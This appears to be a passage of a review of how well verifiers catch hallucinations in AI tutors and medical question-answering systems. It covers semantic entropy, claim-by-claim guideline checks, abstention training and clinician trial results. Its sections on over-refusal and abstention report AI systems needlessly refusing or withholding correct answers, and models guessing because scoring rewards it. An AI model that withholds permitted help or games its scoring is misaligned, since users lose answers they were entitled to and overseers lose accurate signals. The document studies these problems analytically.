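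Hossain and colleagues also ran a pilot with ten undergraduates, who each solved one task with EduGuard and a similar one with the GPT-4o-mini tutor. They averaged 81.2% on a test after using EduGuard and 74.2% after using the other tutor, and they relied on EduGuard less. But the tutors differed in their generator, access to course material and hint policy, as well as in the verifier. This design could not isolate the verifier's effect, even with many more students.

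*TEACHMATEGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes science exam questions for teachers in Bangladesh, and its results have a similar problem. An automatic scorer rated the questions' faithfulness to the textbook 0.96 with the program's verifier and 0.79 without it. Yet the verifier only flags doubtful questions for the teacher without changing them, so switching it off should not affect the questions. Perhaps the higher score covers only questions that passed the verifier, in which case the result mainly shows that the scorer and the verifier agree.

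### Mistakes that only running the code would reveal

Hossain and colleagues examined 110 of EduGuard's errors by hand. In 31% of them, the retrieved passages were missing or too vague. Another 18% came from questions that expressed a concept in Bangla while the notes used the English term. So about half of the errors were search failures, which a better entailment model would not fix. Overly cautious refusals made up 15%, and hints that were too broad or too narrow made up 12%.

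The remaining 24% were errors about what code does. Suppose the tutor tells a student that a loop over `range(1, 5)` prints the numbers 1 to 5, when it stops at 4. The notes may explain how `range` works, but they do not describe this student's loop. The entailment model would have to apply the general rule to that loop, and it was trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences. Running the loop would show the error immediately.

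Course material also cannot confirm some true claims. "Your counter never changes inside the loop" may be what the student needs to hear, but no passage in the notes can support it because it is about the student's program. Checking against course material therefore works better for questions about concepts than for debugging.

Hossain and colleagues suggest adding code execution to EduGuard. Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, had already built a verifier that uses it. GPT-4 writes a hint for the student and a longer explanation of the bug. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, then plays the student. It tries to repair the program ten times with the explanation and ten times without it, and the exercise's automatic tests show which repairs work. The hint passes only if the explanation adds at least three working repairs, or if at least five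 of the ten repairs work with the explanation and no more work without it. After three failed attempts at a hint, the system gives none, and a human tutor can step in.

Two people judged the hints for 79 faulty student programs in three sets of exercises. Without the check, about 11% of hints were wrong, unclear or otherwise unsatisfactory. The check reduced this to about 4% of released hints, but it left 17 programs (22%) without a hint. When GPT-4 replaced the weaker model as the simulated student, more hints passed, but the share of them that were satisfactory fell from 95% to 85% on the basic algorithm exercises, presumably because GPT-4 could repair some programs despite a bad explanation.

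This method needs a set of tests for every exercise, and it measures whether an explanation helps, not whether each sentence in it is true. More recent evidence still suggests that running code is the right way to catch some of the worst errors. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), a study of 215 students, 92.5% of the written hints were helpful, but only 66% of the AI-generated test cases were valid. A test case pairs an input with the output a correct program should give, so running a correct solution would reveal most of the invalid ones.

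### Human tutors checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week classroom trial of LearnLM in five UK secondary schools that use Eedi, a mathematics platform. LearnLM drafted chat messages to students aged 13 to 15 who had answered a question wrongly. Seventeen qualified teachers, working as tutors, approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it. They sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged, and a later review found factual errors in five of the 3,617 (0.1%).

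The true rate is probably higher, because the later review looked for errors among the drafts that tutors had edited and would have missed any that tutors had approved by mistake. People who review AI drafts do not always work out their own answer before reading. In a preliminary study for *ValiAssist* (2026), ten people with teaching experience reviewed AI feedback on a Python exercise. They studied the student's code and formed their own view before reading the feedback in only about 12% of cases.

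Even so, the rate is remarkably low for a model built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well behind the best models. This is probably largely because Eedi's prompt gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the correct answer and the misconception behind the mistake. The drafts were also short and often just asked the student a question, which left little room for false statements.

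An automatic check would have had few errors to catch. If it had caught four of the five errors and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the good drafts, EduGuard's over-refusal rate at its normal setting, it would have held up about 350 good drafts, or 88 for each error caught. Even if the review had missed nine out of ten errors, so that there were really 50, the check would still have stopped about nine good drafts for each error caught.

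The type of error also affects which checks are useful. Two of the five drafts misquoted the answer option the student had chosen, in one case calling it "Certain" when it was "Impossible". Another asked for three numbers instead of two, one contained stray Chinese characters, and one gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. Checking a draft against a textbook could not reveal a misquoted option, but a few lines of ordinary code could catch one, with almost no false alarms, by comparing the quoted option with the question. At this base rate, a few such narrow checks look more useful than a general verifier.

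The tutors also made many edits that a fact check would not. Of their edits, 44.3% changed the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student move on after getting the answer, and 19.5% changed the tone. Students who had help from LearnLM went on to solve 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone, though the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero. Because tutors supervised LearnLM, this result doesn't show how it would do without them.

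### A second model as the reviewer

Paying a teacher to read every message is expensive, so a school might ask another language model to do it. In *DeanLLM* (first called Dean of LLM Tutors), Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how well such reviewers agree with people. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of AI feedback on computer science assignments, marking, among other things, whether the feedback misread the student's work, contradicted itself or got facts wrong. The table gives the agreement on those three hallucination labels.

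| Reviewer | Labels that match | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, no examples in the prompt | 81% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 100 labelled items | 81% | 0.36 |
| o3-pro, examples in the prompt | 86% | 0.43 |
| Human coders, on average | 90% | 0.70 |

The percentages can overstate how well a reviewer detects hallucinations, because it could match most labels by hardly ever flagging anything. Every automatic reviewer had a much lower kappa than the people did, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures come from only 16 items. The lead of o3-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is also doubtful because the coders were allowed to consult hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while they worked, which could have biased their own labels towards o3-pro's.

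Across all 16 labels taken together, most of which concern teaching quality, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 matched expert judgments about as well as the coders did, but this was not true for hallucinations alone. Qian and colleagues emphasise the overall result. Agreement depends heavily on what the reviewer has to judge. *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, reports almost perfect agreement with experts when the reviewer only had to judge whether a message addressed the study skill it was meant to support.

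DeanLLM then used the fine-tuned reviewer to compare ten models as tutors. The reviewer found at least one hallucination in 19.5% of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, but in only 1% from GPT-4.1 and 0.5% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those figures are roughly right, replacing a small generator with a large one would remove more hallucinations than EduGuard's verifier did.

However, the absolute rates are probably much too low. The reviewer flagged about 4% of the feedback across all ten models. On the human-labelled test set, where the feedback came from largely the same models, its hallucination labels differed from the human ones 19% of the time. If it flagged about 4% there too, people must have marked at least 15% as hallucinations, several times the reviewer's rate.

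## Scoring medical answers by how much repeated answers disagree

When a patient asks about a dose, there may be no document to check the answer against, and a second model may have no more relevant information than the first. A verifier can still ask the generator the same question several times and check whether the answers disagree. Semantic entropy measures that disagreement, even when the answers are free text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents the best-known version.

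### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers, at a setting that lets the generator vary what it writes. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups' shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same and 2.30 if all ten differ. This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The main version also uses the probability that the generator gave to each wording, which some commercial models do not reveal, but the two perform about equally well.

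Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in 24 hours. Nine of the ten answers give 4 g, in wordings such as "4,000 mg" and "eight 500 mg tablets", and one gives 6 g. On a second question, about the starting dose of a less common drug, four answers give 5 mg, three give 10 mg and three give 20 mg.

| Split of the ten answers | Calculation | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
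| 9 and 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the layer would release the first answer and withhold the second, because higher entropy means the repeated answers disagree more. But the score of 0.33 is not a probability, so a hospital would need a graded sample of answers before it could apply the release rule.

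The grouping step is prone to error. One test question asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The year does not imply the day, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. The same mistake can easily happen with medical answers. "4 g" and "4 g, or less with liver disease" would also fall into separate groups, so a generator that sometimes adds a sensible caution would look unsure of the dose. Abbreviations can also cause errors. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that "OD" means once daily in the UK and the right eye in North America.

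The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because the method compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups. They report more stable scores on general question answering, particularly with few samples.

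### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed on the exact wordings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. A detector trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687 and did worse when the questions differed from its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, which is an advantage for a hospital without thousands of graded answers to train on.

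The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long out of date. The researchers left out the source passages that accompany some of the questions, because models given them made too few errors to study. Without sources, a model has to guess at facts it can't recall, and its guesses tend to vary. A clinical system that looks things up would make fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors would probably be arbitrary guesses.

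For longer answers, the method splits the answer into claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. The generator then answers every question three more times, and the claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, an answer with ten claims and two questions per claim would need 60 further answers from the generator, besides the calls for splitting and grouping.

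### Tests on clinical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) ran a much larger medical test, with ten open models and 1,810 four-option exam questions from eleven specialties. The models wrote out their answers and named an option, and the researchers grouped ten samples by that option. This avoids most of the grouping problems, so the results show how semantic entropy performs under favourable conditions.

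On the common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, measuring disagreement among repeated answers worked clearly better than averaging the probability of the words in a single answer. The AUROC was 0.837 versus 0.661 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.861 versus 0.735 for s1.1-32B, both of which reason before answering.

The method does not necessarily detect errors better in more accurate models. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC, although it answered only about half of the common-specialty questions correctly. Presumably its answers varied when a question was too hard for it, and such errors are easy to flag. A high AUROC on a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the method will catch a strong model's mistakes.

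The results also varied by specialty. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.50, no better than chance, in speech-language pathology. Some of this variation is noise. Cardiology and gastroenterology had 145 questions each, and GPT-4.1 got about 90% of them right, so each figure rests on roughly 15 errors. In speech-language pathology, every model, from the smallest to GPT-4.1, got between 27% and 35% of the questions right, although the same models' accuracy differed widely in other specialties. A faulty answer key would explain this at least as well as a gap in all the models' knowledge.

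Testoni and Calixto also tried a score based on a single response. It used the length of the model's reasoning, the number of self-directed questions in it, and how often the word "Wait" appeared. After training on 40% of the questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.793 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.769 for s1.1-32B. It could be useful where ten samples would take too long or cost too much, but it requires access to the model's reasoning, which was not available for the GPT models in the study.

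AUROC does not measure how many answers a hospital would lose by filtering. *Mind the Gap* gives no coverage figures for semantic entropy, but *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* does. In that study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times. Without a filter, 51.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 54.8% of GPT-4.1's were correct. Removing every question with an entropy above 0.3 raised accuracy to 76.3% but left only 334 questions, a coverage of 47%.

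About 79 of those 334 answers, nearly one in four, were still wrong. The filter had withheld roughly 250 wrong answers, about three quarters of the errors, along with more than 100 correct ones. These are old models on a hard task. The result mostly shows that a decent verifier still lets through many errors when the generator is wrong half the time.

### A pipeline that escalates risky answers

Kapadia and Masum (2026), in *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, combine five uncertainty signals in a pipeline developed at San José State University. A medical language model drafts an answer, and the pipeline computes the signals. A decision layer uses them to determine whether to escalate the draft. If the draft is escalated, a guidance layer directs a GPT model, rather than a doctor, to add clinical knowledge.

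They tested the pipeline on three collections of biomedical questions: the expert-labelled and the artificially generated parts of PubMedQA, and BioASQ Task B. At the most sensitive threshold, they report a "safety increase" of up to 38%. The harder collections led to more escalations, and of the signals tested, entropy best separated escalated answers from the rest.

The 38% increase is hard to use because the abstract does not define safety or give the share of answers escalated, and the increase could be relative or in percentage points. If half of the answers were safe at first, a relative increase would bring that to 69%, while an increase in percentage points would bring it to 88%. The best result also came from the most sensitive threshold, which escalates the most answers.

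The finding about entropy may be partly circular. If the system uses entropy to help decide which answers to escalate, escalated answers will have higher entropy whether or not they are more often wrong. A better test would compare the entropy of correct and incorrect answers.

Kapadia and Masum also report that no configuration made the results worse, which they ensured with a method called Revert Baseline. Judging by its name, the method goes back to the first answer if the revision is worse. If it uses the experiment's answer key to decide which is better, the guarantee would not hold in a clinic, where there is no answer key. The GPT model's contribution also needs to be separated from the verifier's. Escalating the same number of answers at random would show how much of the gain comes from picking the right ones to escalate.

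### Errors that come back every time

The main objection to semantic entropy, as with majority voting, is that a model can be consistently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues built the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name KRAS G12C on one attempt and then name KRAS G12D on the next. If it named G12D every time, the entropy would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such consistent errors, including systematic failures of reasoning.

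In the radiology study, about 79 wrong answers passed the filter, roughly a quarter of all the errors, which gives a rough idea of how common consistent errors can be. If the study used natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.3 allows at most one dissenting answer in 15, so the model must have given essentially the same wrong answer almost every time. Some of these could be marking errors, but it is hard to believe most were.

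Kim and colleagues tested eleven models on seven kinds of medical task. In physician audits, 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations came from faulty causal or temporal reasoning, not from gaps in knowledge. Such an error might be blaming a drug for a symptom that began before the patient took it. If semantic entropy only caught gaps in knowledge, it would miss about two thirds of the remaining hallucinations, and the objection would be much stronger.

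That conclusion doesn't follow, because the audits classified errors by their cause, and an error in reasoning can be as arbitrary as a guessed fact. ChatGPT's mistakes on linear equations were errors in working, yet voting removed nearly all of them. To test the objection, someone would have to ask the model each failed question ten more times and count how often it repeated the same wrong answer. Until then, the 64–72% is a reason for concern but is not enough to estimate the share of errors that semantic entropy would miss.

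Artsi and colleagues describe a study by Bischof and colleagues that compared GPT-4 with established drug interaction-checking software on real patients' medication lists. The standard method found 280 clinically relevant potential interactions and GPT-4 found 80. For QTc prolongation, a dangerous effect on heart rhythm, the standard method found 85 and GPT-4 found 8, or 19 when prompted specifically for that effect. If GPT-4 misses the same interaction in all ten answers, the omission produces no disagreement. Bischof and colleagues did see some variation when they repeated identical queries, so sampling might expose a few of the missing interactions, but the specialised software is clearly the better check here.

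Kim and colleagues' other results suggest that a hospital should improve the generator before it buys a verifier. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, which removed more than three quarters of the errors without withholding any answers. General-purpose models also hallucinated less than models specialised in medicine, with a median of 76.6% of responses free of hallucination compared with 51.3%. A hospital might easily assume that specialised models hallucinate less, and add a filter to one instead of considering a general-purpose model.

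### The cost in withheld answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, measured how many good answers are lost under several methods of abstaining. They used trivia questions, not medical ones, but they counted useful and needless refusals separately, which few medical studies do. One method was self-consistency, in which the system samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. Another was knowledge probing, which trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong.

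Their own method, VeriFY, trains a model to check itself. The training examples have five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A stronger model writes a second question that probes the answer, for instance by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the probing question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in view.
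5. The stronger model judges whether the first and revised answers agree. If they do, the example ends with an answer, and if not, with an abstention.

Some of these examples contain false answers, which the model could learn during training. To prevent this, Altinisik and colleagues keep the steps with false answers as context but don't train the model to reproduce them. After training, the model runs the check itself as it writes, without repeated sampling.

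The table shows results per 100 questions for two of the eight models, using the variant of VeriFY that excludes everything up to the last false answer. A "good answer withheld" is one that the original model got right and the changed system refused to give.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Good answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, unchanged | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
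| Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 79.9 | 14.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that self-consistency and knowledge probing reduce errors mainly by abstaining, which also removes many correct answers. VeriFY also works by abstaining, since it left about 15 of Gemma's 100 questions unanswered, but it is better than knowledge probing at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. Its advantage over self-consistency is tiny for Gemma and large for Llama.

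The Llama result may not be a fair test of repeated sampling. Altinisik and colleagues noticed that smaller Llama and Qwen models often failed to judge whether their own samples agreed, and suggest using a more capable model as the judge. The researchers used such a judge when preparing VeriFY's training examples.

Which method is better also depends on the harm done by a wrong answer. The paper's summary measure, F1, weights wrong answers and needlessly withheld ones equally, and VeriFY beats self-consistency on it for Llama, 91.0 to 83.2. Under the release rule, self-consistency scores 58.4b − 2.1c per 100 questions and VeriFY scores 75.8b − 9.7c, so self-consistency is better when c is more than about 2.3 times b. A question about insulin would easily exceed that ratio, so self-consistency would be the right method there, even though it looks overcautious on trivia.

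A hospital that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it this way, whereas repeated sampling needs only the model's answers. Training examples also carry over poorly between model families, so a hospital that switched families would have to prepare new ones. Gemma-2-9B, trained on examples from a Qwen model, abstained on only 1.5% of questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those it answered.

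Withholding an answer can be less of a drawback if the system then tries the question again with more information. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues let GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 abstain on medical multiple-choice questions. Only when a model abstains do they add facts from an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical concepts and their relationships. Easy questions skip this step, and hard ones get a second attempt before the system gives up on them.

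### Why models guess in the first place

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if generators abstained more readily. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that they guess instead because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A developer who wants a high score has an incentive to build a model that always guesses.

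The Llama results show the problem with counting only correct answers. The unchanged model ranks first with 79.9 and self-consistency ranks last with 58.4, although the unchanged model gives seven times as many wrong answers. Altinisik and colleagues give this problem as their reason for not ranking methods by accuracy.

Better scoring rules that penalise wrong answers would mainly discourage guesses that a model could detect as guesses, which are largely the same errors that semantic entropy catches. They would do much less to prevent a wrong dose that the model gives every time with high confidence. To catch that, the verifier needs information from outside the generator, either from a reference source or from another model that does not share the error.

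## Checking oncology answers claim by claim against guidelines

Clinical guidelines set out the recommended tests and treatments for each type and stage of cancer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system from the Technical University of Munich that checks each claim in an answer against such guidelines and rewrites the claims that fail. It improved far more answers than it made worse, but on new questions it found only about half of the faulty claims. The rest remain in the answer, which doctors may be less inclined to question because it looks thoroughly checked.

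### How the loop works

The generator is OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the same model does the checking.

1. A search finds the seven guideline passages that best match the question, and GPT-4o writes an answer from them.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". The median answer contains seven.
3. For each claim, the search finds seven passages afresh, and GPT-4o uses them to label the claim true or false.
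4. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected claims.

Searching a second time, for each claim, improved both recall and flag precision. Passages that match a general question about treating prostate cancer may not mention the dose in the answer's fourth sentence. The verifier also treats the question as a source. Otherwise, it might flag "the patient is 72", which appears in the question but not in any guideline.

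The verifier gives a verdict instead of a correctness score, so a hospital has no threshold to adjust. Vladika and colleagues found that changing the number of worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect to adjusting a threshold. With no examples, 95% of the claims the verifier flagged were faulty, but it found only 44% of all faulty claims. With four examples, 61% of the flagged claims were faulty, and it found 78% of all faulty claims. They chose four because they considered a missed error worse than a false alarm, which the rewriting step can still dismiss. They also tried combining several verdicts on each claim, which could have supplied a score, but dropped this because it reduced recall.

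The layer never withholds an answer. Coverage is therefore 100%, and the cost of its mistakes appears in answers that the rewriting makes worse.

### What the medical readers found

The researchers tested the loop on 215 questions in four sets. Jan Peeken, a team member with nine years' experience in radiation oncology, wrote 50 questions on prostate cancer for tuning the prompts and 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer for the test. Another 40 were real, anonymised cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several departments agree on a patient's treatment. The last 65 came from an existing set of neurology questions.

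Human readers judged whether each verdict was right and whether the final answer was better or worse than the first draft. Four blinded physicians read the test answers independently and decided by majority, with Peeken breaking ties. A medically trained scientist, supervised by Peeken, was the only reader for the tuning questions and the tumour board cases.

| Question set | Questions | Recall | Flag precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
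| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, test | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The abstract's "up to a 50% overall answer improvement" refers to the tumour board cases, where the reader preferred the final answer to the first draft in 20 of 40 cases. It does not mean that half of the errors disappeared. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) reported this figure as 40% in an earlier preprint with almost the same title, and the journal article does not explain the change. On the test questions, which were read most carefully, the loop improved six answers and made none worse. Across all four sets, it improved 41 answers and made nine worse.

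The tumour board answers had more to correct. They contained 13 claims on average, compared with about seven in the test set, and no guideline passage answered the questions directly. The verifier flagged at least one claim in 32 of the 40 answers. The 50% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure because only one person judged the tumour board results, and the article describes only the test readers as blinded.

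The other headline figure, hallucination detection, is the share of hallucinated claims that the verifier flagged. With GPT-4o, it was 50% on the tuning questions, 38% on the test questions, 25% on the tumour board cases and zero in neurology. At most 2% of the claims were hallucinations, so these percentages are based on very few examples. The 38% could be three out of eight, and the 25% could be one out of four. The abstract's 80% comes from MedGemma 27B, an open medical model from Google, which had the highest rate of seven models on the tuning questions.

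Recall is a more reliable measure because it covers every kind of fault the readers counted: hallucinations, other incorrect information, missing information and missing context. Recall was between 46% and 52% on the three sets not used for tuning, so about half of the faulty claims stayed in the answers. Based on the published percentages, the verifier caught about 34 faulty claims in the tumour board cases and missed about 40, an average of one missed claim per answer.

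The same percentages imply that only about eight of those 34 claims were hallucinations or inaccuracies. Most of the improvement on the tumour board cases must therefore have come from adding missing information or context, perhaps the stage of disease at which a treatment applies. Doctors need that too, but most people would expect a 50% improvement in a paper about hallucinations to mean fewer hallucinations.

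Recall was 78% on the tuning questions but far lower on both the test questions and the neurology questions. Overfitting would produce this drop, because a system tuned too closely to one set of questions does worse on others. Vladika and colleagues argue that the neurology results rule out overfitting, but recall in neurology only matches the already reduced recall on the test questions. Flag precision was higher on the new sets, so the verifier may instead have flagged more sparingly there. In either case, a hospital should plan on a recall of about 50%.

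Rewriting improved at least 92% of correctly flagged claims. It rarely made wrongly flagged claims worse, although in the tumour board cases it made about one in six of them false. The researchers blame irrelevant passages and new hallucinations for the answers that got worse. A separate audit on cardiology guidelines examines such mistakes in more detail.

### Comparison with a simpler correction

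In self-refine, a method that takes less computation than claim-by-claim fact-checking, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without checking separate claims against guidelines. Vladika and colleagues compared the two methods on AMEGA, a benchmark of medical cases with 1,337 marking criteria, using GPT-4o as the marker. GPT-4o's own answers gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-refine. Three recent Gemini models gained about the same from either method. Fact-checking was significantly better only for MedGemma (2.4 points against 1.0) and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model (4.4 against 0.8).

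These scores are a doubtful measure of medical quality. Before any correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.0 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 20.2, although Llama is very unlikely to be the better model. The researchers suspect the cause is their prompts, which they had optimised for GPT models. Answers probably also score higher on AMEGA when they cover more points, and self-refine can add points more freely than a check of existing claims can. Still, a GPT-4.1 judge also found no change in GPT-4o's correctness on the 50 tuning answers, which it rated 66 out of 100 before and after the loop.

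The choice of model made a bigger difference. With MedGemma in place of GPT-4o, the loop improved 30% of the tuning answers and made 6% worse. With OpenBioLLM 70B, another medical model, it improved 4% and made 10% worse. Because the loop can do net harm, a hospital that wants to run an open model on its own computers would have to repeat the human evaluation with that model. It would also have to process and generate about ten times as much text as the first draft needs.

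### A large rise in trust

A hospital might value the links to the guidelines as much as the corrections. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, ran a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to cancer treatment recommendations. When the recommendation came as separate claims, each linked to its source guideline, the share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation. Six members of the trial team also worked on the fact-checking loop, and Vladika and colleagues cite the trial as evidence relevant to the loop's trustworthiness.

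However, clinicians can trust a system more even if it does not deserve more trust. The trial's abstract does not report whether any recommendations were wrong or, if so, whether clinicians rejected them. A rise in trust only for correct recommendations would be an excellent result, but if trust rose equally for all recommendations, the effect on patients depends on how many errors the verifier removes.

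Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and that clinicians trust right and wrong ones equally often. At 26.9% trust, they accept about 2.7 wrong recommendations. If the loop corrects half of the errors but trust rises to 66.5%, they accept about 3.3 of the remaining five, more than before. The loop would have to correct about 60% of the errors to keep the number from rising, and its recall on new questions was closer to 50%.

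This alone doesn't show that the links do more harm than good, because clinicians in the same example also accept about 63 correct recommendations instead of 24. If b is the benefit of accepting a correct recommendation and c is the harm of accepting a wrong one, as in the release rule, the change does more good than harm unless c is more than about 60 times b. But b may be small, because a correct recommendation helps only a doctor who would otherwise have chosen wrongly. Similarly, a wrong recommendation does harm only if the doctor would otherwise have chosen correctly. To estimate the net effect, researchers need to know what each doctor would have decided alone.

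### When physicians follow wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA, which used Meta's open model Llama-4 Scout, checked whether it had found enough evidence before answering, but it had no verifier for the finished answer.

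Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows the cases in which CORA's answer differed from the physician's and one of the two was right.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
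| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer if CORA's citations looked unconvincing, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if the citations looked convincing. Chanda and colleagues call this pattern "grounding miscalibration" and suggest that a citation that is on topic but doesn't prove the answer may be more dangerous than no citation.

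Their data support the pattern better than the explanation for it. Physicians were not randomly assigned good or bad citations, and all of them saw citations. They also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have rated the passages more generously. In that case, the change of mind would have affected the rating, not the other way around. The 35% figure is also based on only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

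Overall, the physicians erred more often by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored higher by copying it every time. They did not adopt its correct answer in 61 cases where they had been wrong, and they switched to its wrong answer in 17 cases where they had been right. Too little trust therefore did more harm than too much, if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

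The figures are less encouraging for a verifier that blocks every answer without a supporting citation. If it judged support exactly as these physicians did, it would have blocked 25 of the 48 wrong answers in the lower row. Physicians had already resisted 23 of those, so it would have prevented only two bad changes of mind and left the other 15. It would also have blocked the answers behind 17 good changes of mind.

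A check mostly removes errors that a careful reader would have caught anyway. This is the strongest reason to worry about the errors that survive, even if the check makes no single error more persuasive. The Munich loop has an advantage here because it rewrites faulty claims and may turn a wrong answer into a right one. But its verifier passes a claim when the retrieved passages seem to support it, so the errors it misses will often come with a guideline passage that looks relevant.

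### Whether a linked source lets the doctor check

When CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they saw no support for its answer in 25 of 48 cases, so checking the passages exposed about half of these errors. The physicians had good conditions for checking, because the passages were on the screen with the relevant sentences highlighted, and they had to rate each passage before continuing. Links are usually defended as letting the doctor read the source and decide, but a doctor in a busy clinic, with nothing to make him open the link, would probably catch fewer errors.

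Links can also point to the wrong guideline passage. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the passage that best matched each claim, its first choice was correct 75% of the time, and its first three choices included the correct passage 91.9% of the time. A doctor who opens only the first link would therefore reach the wrong passage for one claim in four. Showing three passages would largely solve this, but doctors would have more to read.

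*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), an essay by a physician, divides checking an answer into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the source contains the claim, that the answer interprets the source correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A link to the source speeds up the first step but helps much less with the others. For example, every sentence about a cancer drug can match the guideline even though the patient has a heart condition that rules the drug out. Checking claims one at a time may miss this error because no single claim is false.

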